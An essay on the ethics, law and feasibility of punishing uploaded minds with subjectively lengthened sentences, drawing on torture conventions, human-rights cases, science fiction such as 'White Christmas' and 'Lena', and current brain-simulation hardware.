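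The public could badly misjudge a sped-up prisoner's punishment whichever way the sentence is counted. If an upload is sentenced to four clock years and lives through 4,000, neighbours who picture an ordinary four-year term will greatly underestimate the punishment. If it is sentenced to four lived years and comes home within days, they may conclude that the court let it off.

Courts might avoid this by announcing sentences in years lived. Kolber illustrates how much names matter with an invented punishment called "boxing", in which each offender gets a cubic cell with sides equal to their own height. Tall prisoners get bigger cells, and nobody feels this is unfair.

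Victims may not accept a sentence counted in years lived. The magazine Eastwest describes a hypothetical murderer who serves forty years in one night, and questions whether victims or society would think it enough. Thiriot (2017), in *Altering Prisoners' Sense of Time*, raises the same worry about drugs that would change how long a sentence feels. Thiriot appeals to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies any experience a person wants. Nozick concluded that people would prefer real life to the machine, and Thiriot infers that the reality we share matters more than our private experience. But Nozick's example shows at most that experience isn't all that matters. Thiriot's argument is also weaker against uploads than against drugs, since an upload would actually live through the decades.

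### Deterrence, protection and reform

Deterrence depends on the punishment people expect. As Gray notes, what a prisoner goes through afterwards adds nothing to the fear that was supposed to prevent the crime. Four thousand years in a cell sounds terrifying, but if they pass in a few days of clock time, someone tempted to steal may think mostly about how soon they would be home. Even if people understood the threat, it might deter little crime. Kolber, writing in 2009, cited growing evidence that longer sentences deter only slightly more crime, alongside evidence that harsher prison conditions deter more. Speeding up a prisoner lengthens the sentence without improving the chance of catching anyone, so it would not deter offenders who expect to get away with it.

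Incapacitation depends only on clock time. Kolber observes that locking up a car thief prevents thefts however the thief feels about it. Pausing an uploaded offender would prevent crime just as well and cause the offender no distress during the pause.

Thiriot argues that making prisoners feel they had spent a very long time in prison could serve only retribution and would not rehabilitate them. That is plausible for a drug that leaves someone confused and cut off from other people. But an upload whose teachers ran as fast as it did could spend four lived years learning a trade or in therapy, and the trade would still exist when it was released. Thiriot also mentions payments to victims as a goal of prison work, and an upload whose work needed only a computer might earn four years' wages in 35 hours.

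It is harder to say when attempts at reform should stop. Roache asks whether it would be fair to hold someone for hundreds of years on the off-chance of reforming them. With a large enough speed-up, the prisoner would live through those centuries while the public hardly noticed them, so there would be little pressure to give up.

### Speed as mercy

A sentence that is short in clock time could spare the prisoner's family a long separation. At k = 1,000, a term of thirty years lived takes eleven days by the clock, so the prisoner's children do not grow up without a parent, and elderly parents are still alive at the end. This fits Roache's preference for quick, humane punishment, which she thought would be better for both society and offenders.

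Evidence about life after prison supports her. According to Gray's summary of the research, people adapt to prison fairly quickly but adapt much less well to being released. They face stigma and poor job prospects, have lost touch with family and friends, and often report being less happy than they were in prison. Bronsteen and colleagues argue that the state should count these foreseeable effects as part of a sentence's severity. Many of these effects come from being away while years pass for everyone else, so someone who was away for only eleven days would avoid much of the damage, though not the stigma of a conviction.

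Some practical objections can be answered. A thirty-year term that ends in eleven days leaves no time for an appeal, so the court could wait until all appeals were over before starting it. The operator could pause the prisoner while the parole board met, and slow the prisoner to human speed for a family visit.

Eastwest's main objection is harder to answer. In its example, a murderer wakes after one night with a young body and the memory of a lifetime in isolation, and the writer doubts that anyone should hope for such a thing. Even if the virtual prison provides company, a parent who has been away for thirty lived years may come home almost a stranger to a child who has waited eleven days, remembers last week's quarrel and expects the parent to remember it too.

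A sentence of thirty lived years served in less clock time is merciful only compared with thirty ordinary years. For someone who would otherwise have paid a fine or served a few months, it would be far harsher, however little clock time it took. A court that wanted to be kind could impose fewer lived years instead.

To protect the public from a dangerous offender for thirty clock years, the state would have to pause the upload or keep it locked up after its eleven days, and the children would still grow up without their parent. Speeding up the sentence can therefore spare families only when the public does not need long protection from the offender. In those cases, the main reason left for requiring thirty lived years is retribution, unless the prisoner needs that long to reform.

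## What the law on torture and long sentences would say

A court that thought an offender deserved to experience a thousand years of punishment could impose that sentence only if the law allowed it. No court has ruled on a sped-up sentence, and nobody wrote today's rules with one in mind. Lawyers can still work out how those rules would classify such a sentence, but that would not show whether the rules are right.

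### The definition of torture

The central treaty is the *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (United Nations, 1984). Article 1 defines torture by four elements: severe physical or mental suffering, intention, a purpose such as punishment or extracting a confession, and the involvement or consent of someone acting officially. No state may suspend the ban, according to *Convention against Torture*, a summary by the UN's office on drugs and crime (UNODC).

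In a 2020 report on psychological torture, Nils Melzer, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on torture, listed duration among the things that make suffering severe, along with the victim's age, health and resilience. Some of the methods he describes, such as forcing a prisoner to stand, start mildly and become unbearable. Centuries in a dull virtual cell might do the same. But Melzer wanted courts to judge each case as a whole, so a thousand years in a pleasant virtual village might not qualify as torture, while a month of terror would. Duration should mean the time the victim experiences, because the test is how much the victim suffers. Davies's charge that slowed time would be psychological torture depends mainly on the severity of the suffering.

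Intention is easier to establish. Melzer interprets the law to mean that officials intend severe suffering if it is a reasonably foreseeable result of what they purposely do, whether or not they want it. A government that sped up its prisoners only to save money could not defend itself by saying it meant no harm. An operator who typed a million instead of a thousand by mistake would be negligent, which is not enough for torture. If the operator noticed the mistake and left it uncorrected to punish the prisoner, that could be torture, because deliberate omissions also count.

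A court sentence would easily meet the other two elements. Article 1 names punishment as one of the forbidden purposes, and a prison acts for the state even if a private company runs its computers. Tormenting a stolen copy at home would fall outside the article unless an official had consented or acquiesced, so ordinary criminal law would have to cover it.

### How far "lawful sanctions" reach

A government's best defence would be the end of article 1, which excludes suffering that arises only from "lawful sanctions" or is inherent in or incidental to them. If a parliament legalised sped-up sentences, the government could argue that any suffering they caused was no longer torture.

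In a report to the United Nations (1997), Nigel Rodley, an earlier Special Rapporteur, rejected this kind of argument, which some states had used to defend flogging, stoning and amputation. He answered that if domestic law were enough, a state could make any punishment lawful, however cruel, by passing a law. He thought the exception covered only practices that the international community widely accepts as legitimate, such as imprisonment that meets basic international standards. His reading does not bind courts, but the article names punishment as a possible purpose of torture, and without some such limit the exception would undo the ban on torture as punishment.

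Whether a sped-up sentence passes Rodley's test depends on whether it is a kind of imprisonment or a new punishment. Defenders could argue that it is imprisonment because the prisoner loses only liberty, and that some American courts already impose thousand-year sentences. But those prisoners die after a few decades, so the world's acceptance of imprisonment has never covered anyone serving a thousand years. The defence is much stronger if the prisoner experiences four years in 35 hours, because that is no more time in prison than an ordinary inmate experiences.

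A sentence that fell within the exception could still be cruel, inhuman or degrading, which international law also forbids. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments", but it has done little to limit long sentences. Thiriot cites the law professor Richard Frase, who found that prisoners won only one of the six challenges to the length of a prison term that reached the Supreme Court after 1980.

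In *Virtual Reality as Punishment*, Moncada (2020) expects the Court to be just as reluctant to strike down virtual punishments that legislatures have approved. He argues that a headset simulating solitary confinement should raise no substantial constitutional issue if real solitary confinement is lawful, because only the method differs. He is less sure about a simulated cell that gains a spider every day, which would be torture if the spiders were real. His reasoning assumes that the prisoner's body stays safe in an ordinary cell. An emulation has no such body, and if it is conscious, its fear and pain are as real as any it could have. Speeding it up would change the amount of punishment it experiences as well as the method.

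### Laws about altered minds

The American torture statute, section 2340 of title 18 of the US Code, defines mental torture more narrowly than the UN treaty does. It requires "prolonged mental harm" from one of a few causes, including a threat of imminent death and the use of drugs or "other procedures calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality".

*Personality Disruption as Mental Torture* (Luban and Newell, 2019) argues that the CIA's interrogations after 11 September 2001 were torture under this clause, and traces the methods to older CIA manuals. One from 1983, which the agency used to train Latin American allies, recommended "persistent manipulation of time", including moving clocks forwards or back and serving meals at odd hours. When the CIA revised the manual in 1985, someone added by hand that disorienting a prisoner with irregular meals and sleep causes serious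 psychological damage if it succeeds, and is therefore a form of torture.

Those tricks confuse prisoners about what time it is, whereas raising k makes them experience more time. If the virtual prison speeds up too, the prisoner's senses work normally, so the speed-up alone disrupts nothing. The clause would fit better if the operator sped up the mind but left its surroundings slow, or planned centuries of confinement to break the prisoner's personality. Luban and Newell stress that the procedure only has to be calculated to cause the disruption, whether or not it succeeds.

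The word "prolonged" again raises the question of whether to count clock time or the time the mind experiences. A 2002 Justice Department memo gave disorders lasting months or years as its example of prolonged harm. The department dropped that standard in 2004 without naming a shorter period, and Luban and Newell think days or weeks are enough. If a mind is sped up a million times, a mental breakdown that it experiences for a year takes about half a minute of clock time. The statute is about harm to a mind, and this mind would have been ill for a year, though a lawyer who insisted on clock time could call the harm brief.

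The federal torture statute would rarely apply to a prison, however a court interpreted its wording, because it exempts suffering incidental to lawful sanctions and covers only torture committed outside the United States. It would not cover a sped-up prison on a server in Virginia, but it might cover one that American officials ran on a server abroad.

The Organization of American States' *Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture*, in force since 1987, goes further. Under article 2, torture includes methods "intended to obliterate the personality of the victim" or to diminish the victim's physical or mental capacities, even if they cause no pain or anguish. Its exception for lawful measures is also narrower, because it does not cover measures that use the methods the article forbids. An operator who rewrote a prisoner's character could therefore be committing torture even if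 the prisoner enjoyed it. Whether a long sentence counted as torture under this clause would depend largely on intent, since a prisoner's personality might dissolve over a thousand years without anyone intending it.

Melzer thought this question had become more urgent because advances in neurotechnology and artificial intelligence might let torturers suppress or manipulate a victim's experience of suffering. He thought excusing torturers because the victim felt nothing or could not remember the torture would defeat the purpose of the ban. The same reasoning would apply to an operator who erased a prisoner's memory of the sentence before release.

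### A right to mental integrity

Some legal scholars would protect the mind directly. Shaw (2022), in *Neuroscience, Criminal Sentencing, and Human Rights*, discusses a moral right to mental integrity, which the state can infringe by deliberately changing someone's mental states in ways that bypass their reason. This is wrong because it disrespects the person as a rational agent, even if it causes no suffering. Shaw's examples are treatments meant to stop people reoffending, such as drugs that lower testosterone in sex offenders, but the argument extends to a drug that distorts a prisoner's sense of time.

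It extends less easily to an emulation. A speed-up by itself leaves the prisoner able to reason, reflect, argue and change their mind, but centuries of imprisonment might damage those abilities. A government could reply that any decline was an unwanted side effect, as defenders of ordinary prisons do. Shaw thinks a state cannot use that excuse if it refused a less damaging alternative. The operator of an emulation always has one, because they can end the sentence sooner.

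Shaw recommends letting offenders choose between prison and treatment when both are humane and similarly effective. On the same principle, a court might let an uploaded offender choose between thirty years at human speed and thirty years of experience run in eleven days. But a choice between two cruel punishments would not make either respectful, as Shaw notes with the example of waterboarding and thumbscrews.

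Much of this is an argument for changing the law. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading punishment. The European Court of Human Rights has so far focused on suffering, but Shaw wants judges to read the article as protecting rational agency even where nobody suffers.

### The prospect of release

The same court has limited life sentences. In *Vinter and Others v United Kingdom* (2013), three murderers challenged their whole-life orders. The court held that a life sentence breaches article 3 unless the prisoner has a prospect of release and a way to have the sentence reviewed. It found clear international support for a first review within 25 years. One judge, Ann Power-Forde, wrote that even people who commit the most terrible crimes "carry within themselves the capacity to change", and that denying them all hope would be degrading.

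The court later found a breach in *Murray v Netherlands* (2016) because the authorities had never given a mentally ill life prisoner the treatment he needed for a realistic chance of release. But in *Hutchinson v United Kingdom* (2017), it accepted whole-life orders after British judges had clarified that ministers must release a prisoner whose detention is no longer justified.

A sentence of a thousand years served in a day has a fixed end, which an emulation would live to see, so it differs from the hopeless life terms in *Vinter*. But the court also required reviews because the grounds for holding someone can weaken as the years pass. Remorse and reform happen in lived time, so if a review is due after 25 lived years, a prisoner running a million times faster than a human needs one after 13 minutes of clock time. The operator could pause the program to hold the review, so the speed of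 the sentence would not excuse skipping it.

### Fifteen days alone

The Mandela Rules, the UN's minimum standards for prisons as revised in 2015, define solitary confinement as keeping a prisoner alone for at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact. They prohibit it for more than 15 days in a row. At k = 1,000, a prisoner would live through 41 years before reaching a limit of 15 clock days, but would reach a limit of 15 lived days in less than 22 minutes of clock time.

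The ordinary meaning of "day" favours counting by the clock, and a guard could reasonably object to counting any other way. But the rule's purpose favours counting days as the prisoner experiences them, because its drafters wanted to prevent the damage that isolation does to people, and that damage builds up in the prisoner's own time. Treaty lawyers interpret words in light of their purpose, and a reading that let a prisoner experience four decades of solitude under a 15-day limit would defeat that purpose. The Mandela Rules are not a treaty, but courts use them to interpret treaties, and there is no obvious reason not to interpret them in the same way.

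The contact must also be meaningful. Conversation with humans at normal speed would be far too slow to be meaningful to the prisoner, so daily visits from them would not end the isolation. Company from other emulations running at the prisoner's speed might end it, if a court accepted conversation between emulations as human contact.

Thiriot argues by analogy with solitary confinement that using drugs to alter prisoners' sense of time could be torture. In Thiriot's view, someone whose time runs differently lives in a reality nobody else shares, and may develop the anxiety, paranoia and depression found in isolated prisoners. Thiriot concedes, however, that nobody has studied the effects of such drugs. The analogy applies to an emulation only if the emulation runs fast and alone.

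### Whether an emulation is a person

All of these rules protect persons. The UN treaty concerns suffering inflicted "on a person", the American statute refers to "another person", and the Mandela Rules start from prisoners' dignity as human beings. An emulation would have to count as a person before any of them applied to it.

Several American states have passed laws that might prevent an uploaded human from being recognized as a legal person. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, and North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from its definition of a person in 2023. The legislators were not thinking of uploaded humans. A lawyer for an upload could argue that its intelligence is not artificial, since engineers copied it from a person rather than designing it. The state could answer that an upload is software,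 or that the computer it runs on is an inanimate object.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. It defines AI broadly enough to include any software that simulates humanlike cognitive functions and computes its outputs, which describes an emulation almost exactly. State laws like this could not decide who counts as a person under the federal Constitution or an international treaty, but they would govern much of an upload's daily life, including whether it could own property or sign a contract.

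People might sign away their protection. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin examine the television comedy *Upload*, in which dying customers accept a company's terms of service and become data that the company can edit, slow down or delete. They argue that existing contract and copyright law could lead to a similar result, because under it whatever a computer produces belongs to someone else.

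A government would find it awkward to deny personhood to an upload it wanted to punish. To make an upload serve a convict's sentence, the government must maintain that the upload is the convict, who is a person with a right not to be tortured. If the upload is only software, it committed no crime. Copies that no court has accused of anything are in more danger, because their owners could run them at any speed and for any purpose without having to claim that they were people.

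## Stretched time as punishment in fiction

Novelists and screenwriters imagined what the owner of a digital copy of a person's mind might do with it long before lawyers had reason to. Their stories show what people find frightening about stretched time. In some of the most influential, a drug, a machine or a malicious computer stretches time for a living person rather than a copy.

### "White Christmas"

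The best-known example of a sped-up mind in fiction is in "White Christmas", a 2014 special of the British television series *Black Mirror*, written by Charlie Brooker. In the story, a company can copy a customer's mind into a small device called a cookie, and a technician can set how fast time passes for the copy. Brooker started with a comic idea about somebody who puts a consciousness into a toaster, then realised that it was a nightmare.

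In the Black Mirror episode *White Christmas*, Greta, a rich woman who is very particular about toast, has herself copied so that the copy can run her house. The copy wakes up believing that she is Greta and refuses to work. Matt, the technician whose job is to break such copies, leaves her in a white room that contains only a control panel. According to the Black Mirror Wiki, he makes three weeks pass for her in a few seconds, and when she still refuses, he makes six months pass. She then submits at once and makes the toast the next morning.

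If the six months took ten seconds, the copy ran about 1.6 million times faster than a human. She suffered because she was alone in an empty room, and she would have suffered just as much if Matt had left her there for six months at human speed. But no customer would wait half a year for her to start making breakfast. The speed-up makes it practical to do something cruel that would otherwise take too long.

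The police in the episode use a cookie differently, to get a confession. Joe Potter has killed his former girlfriend's father, and her small daughter froze to death after going outside for help. Joe won't confess, so the police copy him and send Matt into the simulation to win the copy's trust. They spend five years in a snowbound cabin while 70 minutes pass at the police station, a speed-up of about 38,000 times. The copy eventually confesses, and the police charge the original.

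Nobody needs the copy any more. An officer sets it to experience 1,000 years a minute, loops the song that was playing during the killing, and leaves the copy running until after Christmas. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the copy runs about 526 million times faster than real time and experiences 1.44 million years in one real day. A reader commenting on Reactor's *Technology is the Worst Gift in Black Mirror* (2014) assumed that the officers stayed away for a little over two days, and estimated that the song would play some 350 billion times. If an officer had second thoughts and took ten seconds to reach the switch, the copy would experience another 167 years.

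No court has sentenced this copy. The original Joe is going to prison for the same deaths, so Joe suffers twice, as Doux Reviews (2015) points out. Brooker supposed in Den of Geek's *Black Mirror interview* that the characters get their just deserts "within this story", but on another occasion he said of Joe's punishment that "he did and he didn't" deserve it.

Richard Morgan's novel *Altered Carbon* (2002) gives interrogators a similar power. People in its future carry a digital record of their minds in an implant at the base of the skull, so a torturer can load a captive into a simulation without harming the body. When interrogators capture Takeshi Kovacs, a former soldier working as an investigator, they put him in the virtual body of a young woman and torture him there. If a virtual prisoner dies, the interrogators can start again, so unlike ordinary torturers they don't have to stop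 before they kill the person they are questioning. Virtual time can also run much faster than clock time, so days of torture need not take the interrogators long.

### Long sentences for living brains

In "Hard Time", a 1996 episode of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, a people called the Argrathi convict the engineer Miles O'Brien of espionage after he asks too many questions about their technology. He experiences twenty years in a cell, then wakes to find that only a few hours have passed and that he is wired to a machine. The official who releases him calls the method "more efficient, and much more effective" than a large prison system, as quoted in Hemenover's *Episode Synopsis*. O'Brien has already served the sentence by the time his own side hears about the charge. Roache cited the episode as a precedent and suspected that somebody might one day seriously argue for using technology to punish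 more severely.

If "a few hours" means three, the speed-up would be about 58,000 times. As with Cognify, that is far too much for living neurons, so the machine cannot simply have run O'Brien's brain faster. In the script, the official describes the sentence as a set of memories. But according to TV Tropes, the station's doctor, Julian Bashir, says that these are not false memories and that O'Brien was in an accelerated simulation, where he could react and make choices.

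This matters because, near the end of the twenty years, a starving O'Brien killed his cellmate and only friend, Ee'char, over food that Ee'char was secretly saving for both of them. If O'Brien was making choices in a simulation, he really did attack someone he believed was real. If the Argrathi wrote the memory, they invented the killing and made him feel guilty for it. O'Brien thinks it makes no difference, since he wanted Ee'char to die. But if the memory was implanted, he may never have wanted that.

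The episode is mostly about what happens after release. O'Brien hoards food, sleeps on the floor, sees Ee'char on the station and stops going to counselling. His wife is still pregnant, and his daughter Molly has hardly had time to miss him. When Molly pesters him to look at a drawing, he nearly hits her, and he is so appalled that he goes off to kill himself. Bashir talks him out of it. Jammer's Reviews' *Hard Time* says torture would be a better word than therapy for what the Argrathi did.

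*The Outer Limits*, an American anthology series, used a similar machine the same year in "The Sentence". The machine's inventor hopes to replace prison with a simulated term that takes very little clock time, and then goes through one. In the Australian film *OtherLife* (2017), based loosely on Kelley Eskridge's novel *Solitaire*, Ren Amari has developed a drug that gives people long experiences in moments. She hopes it will help her brother, who is in a coma, while her business partner sees prisons as a market. Ren also ends up inside her own invention, spending a year in a virtual solitary cell.

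Putting the inventor in the cell is a neat way to make them experience what they have been selling, but it also makes the moral easy. An inventor who served the year, came out in reasonable health and recommended the punishment would be a more awkward case.

### Torment without an end

The ending of "White Christmas" draws partly on Stephen King's story "The Jaunt" (1981), in which teleportation takes no time for the body but seems endless to anyone awake for it. The authorities offer a condemned murderer a pardon if he teleports while awake. He comes out, says "It's eternity in there" and drops dead. Nobody designed the journey as a punishment, and no operator could shorten it.

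In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer called AM has wiped out humanity except for five people, whom it hates and has kept alive and tormented for 109 years. When Ted, the narrator, helps the other four to die, AM turns him into a soft creature that cannot harm itself, and alters his sense of time for its own amusement. Ted says it took him ten months to say the word "now".

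In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the computer AM alters Ted's sense of time, and Ted says it took him ten months to say one word. This could mean opposite things. If ten months passed on a clock while he said the word, AM had slowed his mind almost to a stop, and he experienced very little in that time. If the word took a moment but felt like ten months, AM had made the moment feel far longer. Ellison doesn't say which, and readers can find the line frightening without working out whether Ted is suffering more or less.

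In Greg Bear's *Queen of Angels* (1990), vigilantes called Selectors punish people they decide have escaped justice, using a device called a hellcrown. It torments victims through their own minds, so a brief session can be a severe sentence. In Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010), civilisations run simulated Hells for the minds of their dead, and defenders argue that fear of Hell makes the living behave. Two academics, Prin and Chay, enter their own species' Hell to gather proof that it exists. Prin gets out and testifies, but Chay stays behind and gives up hope, which makes her hard for the demons to hurt. She then lives a long, peaceful life in a simulated convent before she finds herself back in Hell.

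Banks, like the legal scholars who worried that prisoners get used to prison, noticed that people adapt to punishment. A torturer with unlimited time has to counter that adaptation. In "White Christmas", for example, the radio comes back louder every time Joe smashes it.

*Black Mirror* returned to the subject in "Black Museum" (2017). A showman, Rolo Haynes, persuades Clayton Leigh, a convicted murderer, to sign over his digital self before his execution. Visitors to the museum then pay to pull a lever that electrocutes the copy, and each leaves with a souvenir containing another tiny copy, kept in the moment of agony. The pain lasts because nobody ever switches the souvenir off, not because the copy runs fast. Whether each souvenir adds a separate wrong depends on how copies count morally. *Thief of Truth* (2025) describes a virtual reality comic in which an artificial intelligence locks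 a man in a place where time has stopped until he can guess the name of a singer. He eventually guesses it, but clones of him are suffering the same thing in countless other times and places.

### Copies at work

The story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, the first human brain scan that a computer could run. The scan is of a graduate student called Miguel Acevedo. The file has spread widely against his wishes, and people run it to do dull work. The article explains in an even, helpful tone which methods make a new instance cooperate and what kinds of job suit it.

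MMAcevedo is useful to its operators partly because it doesn't know what happens to uploads. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (2023) notes that the scan was made before the scandals that taught people to fear uploading, and compares it with a language model whose knowledge stops at a certain date. Someone scanned later would know what was coming, but every new instance of MMAcevedo wakes up unaware of it. An operator who has worn out one instance can start another.

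Other writers have followed qntm. Ngo's *Masterpiece* (2024) imagines a cheerful announcement for the fourth annual competition in modifying copies of MMAcevedo, with the theme "Weird and Wonderful" and a bigger prize pool than before. In the animated series *Pantheon* (2022), a company kidnaps an engineer, uploads him and puts him to work in a virtual office.

These stories are closer to Greta's than to Joe's. The employer is not trying to make the copy suffer and would probably prefer that it didn't, but does not ask because asking would cost more.

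### Who controls the time, and who sees

| Work | Who controls the time | Who suffers | Who watches | What the writer treats as the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "White Christmas" (Greta) | A technician | A copy | The technician | Breaking a person into service |
| "White Christmas" (Joe) | Police officers | A copy | Nobody | Needless cruelty at the touch of a button |
| *Altered Carbon* | Criminal interrogators | A captive's digitised mind | The interrogators | Torture that death cannot end |
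| "Hard Time" | A government | A living, innocent man | Nobody who will help | Lasting damage that officials call efficient |
| "The Sentence" | An inventor | Living convicts, then the inventor | The people testing it | Faith in an untried machine |
| *OtherLife* | A company | The living inventor | The company | Selling an invention as a prison |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | A computer | Living people | The computer | Hatred that refuses them death |
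| *Queen of Angels* | Vigilantes | Living people | The vigilantes | Private vengeance |
| *Surface Detail* | Whole civilisations | Minds of the dead | Demons, and two investigators | Torture as public policy |
| "Black Museum" | A showman | A copy of an executed man | Paying visitors | Pain as entertainment |
| "Lena" | Anyone who has the file | A copy | Nobody | Treating a person as equipment |

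AM is the only one of these torturers that would have gone to great trouble to make someone suffer. Most of the others are doing a job, and several are in a hurry to get home. Doux Reviews compares the officers in "White Christmas" to cyberbullies, who find cruelty easier when a screen separates them from the victim. According to Doux Reviews, the officers condemn Joe's copy to a thousand years simply because it takes one click. The A.V. Club's *Black Mirror* critic picks out one officer's remark, "It's Christmas", as the moment that sums up this attitude.

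The click hides how much computing power Joe's last setting would need. Even if the power required rose only in proportion to speed, it would be about 526 million times that of an ordinary run, an expense a real police station would notice. Writers leave this expense out because a free dial is more frightening, but cost might protect copies from the most extreme settings even where no one had moral objections.

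Witnesses help less than one might hope. The visitors to the Black Museum see exactly what they are doing and have paid to do it. Prin, who had to go into Hell to get his evidence, is the only witness whose evidence might change anything.

### What people have argued from the stories

The A.V. Club interprets "White Christmas" as a story about mercy, because each of its inventions makes it harder for people to recover from their mistakes. Reactor points out that Matt is kinder to a living client than to either copy, and that everyone treats the copies as disposable. Both readings fit a million-year sentence, which gives no one a chance to relent.

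Monica Byrne's recent story "Golden Rule" has no stretched time in it, but it imagines a society that has given up on reform and matches each criminal's suffering to the victim's. In *The Purpose of Punishment*, a response published in May 2026, the lawyer McDonald points out that even the officials who run this system know an exact match is impossible, because a crime comes as a shock and a punishment does not. They aim for equal trauma instead. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to convert a short, terrible crime into a long, mild sentence. McDonald also describes a client who killed someone at 18, was violent for his first seven years in prison, and then spent more than twenty years becoming a respected mentor to younger inmates. McDonald is willing to grant that the criminal in the story deserves to suffer, but asks whether the rest of us deserve to inflict that suffering.

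The writers themselves are wary of having their stories read as predictions. The headline of The Independent's *Charlie Brooker interview* quotes Brooker as saying that the *Black Mirror* stories "are not warnings". A year after "Lena", qntm published an essay called "'Lena' isn't about uploading", and a reader in MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) remarked that the site's earlier discussion had been almost entirely about hypothetical uploads rather than the present. If "Lena" is about how employers treat people now, a reader's anger at it is weak evidence about emulations.

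### Faces and vivid cases

It is hard to tell how much of the horror in these stories comes from the length of time, because the prisoners also suffer in other ways. Joe's copy has a maddening song, a dead child outside the window and nobody to talk to, and O'Brien is starving. A retributivist would need to think about a prisoner who spends a thousand years in a pleasant virtual village with a library, but no one has made a successful television episode about that case, and perhaps no one could. A fairer test would keep everything in the cabin the same and change only the number of years. Viewers would probably be nearly as upset if the officer had chosen ten years a minute, which suggests that the exact length has little effect on their reaction.

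The audience watches Joe smash a few radios and has to imagine the remaining million years. These scenes show only the beginning, when he is still shocked and fighting, and it is natural to assume that the rest is the same or worse.

The casting also discourages viewers from asking whether a computer program can be frightened, which philosophers have not settled. Oona Chaplin plays both Greta and the copy, so viewers see a frightened woman in a white room. Matt's customers see a plastic egg. If Brooker had shown only the egg, with the copy's pleas as text on a screen, many viewers would have been less sure that anyone was inside, although the program would have been the same. The officers who go home for Christmas may be callous, but they also see an egg rather than a woman. "Lena" has no actor or dialogue, so its readers have to decide for themselves whether Acevedo's copies can suffer.

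The stories also disagree about what very long confinement does to a mind. Joe's copy goes mad. Ted, after more than a century with AM, can still tell his story coherently. O'Brien is badly hurt after twenty years but starts to recover within weeks. Each writer chose the outcome that the plot needed, unconstrained by facts about brains or computers.

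## Whether an emulated mind could be run fast and survive centuries

Novelists can ignore facts about brains and computers that would limit a real sped-up sentence. To fit a thousand years into a day, a computer would have to run a person's mind about 365,000 times faster than normal, and the mind would have to keep working through ten centuries of experience.

### The limits on speed

Bostrom and Yudkowsky estimated a millionfold speed-up by comparing neurons' firing rates and signal speeds with what physics allows. That is an upper bound, since a transistor can switch billions of times a second but does far less than a neuron. A computer needs many operations to calculate what one neuron does next, and must then pass the result to thousands of other simulated neurons.

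Distance also limits how fast an emulation could run. A signal on the fastest nerve fibre takes about a millisecond to cross a brain 17 centimetres long. At a speedup of k = 1,000,000, the computer would have to deliver that signal in about a nanosecond, and light travels about 30 centimetres in that time. Slower fibres would allow more time, but a computer that matched the fastest ones could not be much bigger than a brain. Today's human-scale simulations need thousands of chips. At k = 1,000 the limit is about 300 metres, which is enough for a data centre, although network equipment adds further delays.

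Nobody knows how much computing an emulation would need. Estimates in the 2008 roadmap ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much biological detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a cluster of 100,000 graphics chips that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, it would run a human brain 100,000 times faster than a biological one if the lowest estimate is right, and ten billion times slower if the highest is.

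Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has roughly tripled every two years, while the capacity of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. If both trends continued, a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 years for processing and 41 years for the links.

### Simulations that run now

The biggest brain simulations are slower than life, and the fastest ones are small or very simple:

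| System | Neurons | Synapses | Speed compared with life | Clock time for one simulated day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Twin Brain, human scale | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 times slower | 65 to 119 days |
| Cerebellum, human scale | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 times slower | 19 months |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 to 10 million | 26 billion | Up to 32 times slower | Up to 32 days |
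| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 20 times faster | 72 minutes |
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 512 | About 131,000 | About 1,000 times faster | 86 seconds |

The Digital Twin Brain, a model the size of a human brain, runs at least 65 times slower than real time, so a simulated thousand-year sentence would take at least 65,000 years. Its builders used about 14,000 graphics chips and estimated the wiring from brain scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes. Each cube contains a huge number of synapses, so the scans are too coarse to give the model any person's memories.

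The mouse cortex simulation has far fewer neurons but much more detail. Researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* gives the count as almost ten million neurons, while Brain/MINDS's *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation* (2025) gives nine million in its full title. The team divided each neuron into hundreds of connected compartments, and according to GeekWire, each simulated second took no more than 32 seconds to compute.

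Hala Point, a computer Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, saves work by updating a simulated neuron only when something happens to it. Intel says the computer can run all of its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. The neurons are highly simplified, and nobody has arranged them into a copy of an animal's brain.

BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits instead of calculating each neuron's next state. A voltage on the chip rises and falls as the voltage across a neuron's membrane does, but about a thousand times faster because the components are so small. An emulation on hardware like this could run fast without a supercomputer. But the circuits largely fix the speed, so an operator could not raise it to a million times normal speed on a whim, as the officer does in "White Christmas".

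None of these systems emulates a human mind. Researchers have not mapped a whole human brain down to its synapses. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field, the largest mapped piece was about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Small errors in a model can also grow as it runs. In one of the most advanced tests, models have to predict 30 seconds of activity in a larval zebrafish's brain. A thousand years is about a billion times longer. People also change unpredictably, so an emulation that drifted from its original would not necessarily be defective, but an operator would need a way to tell ordinary change from a fault.

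### What experts expect

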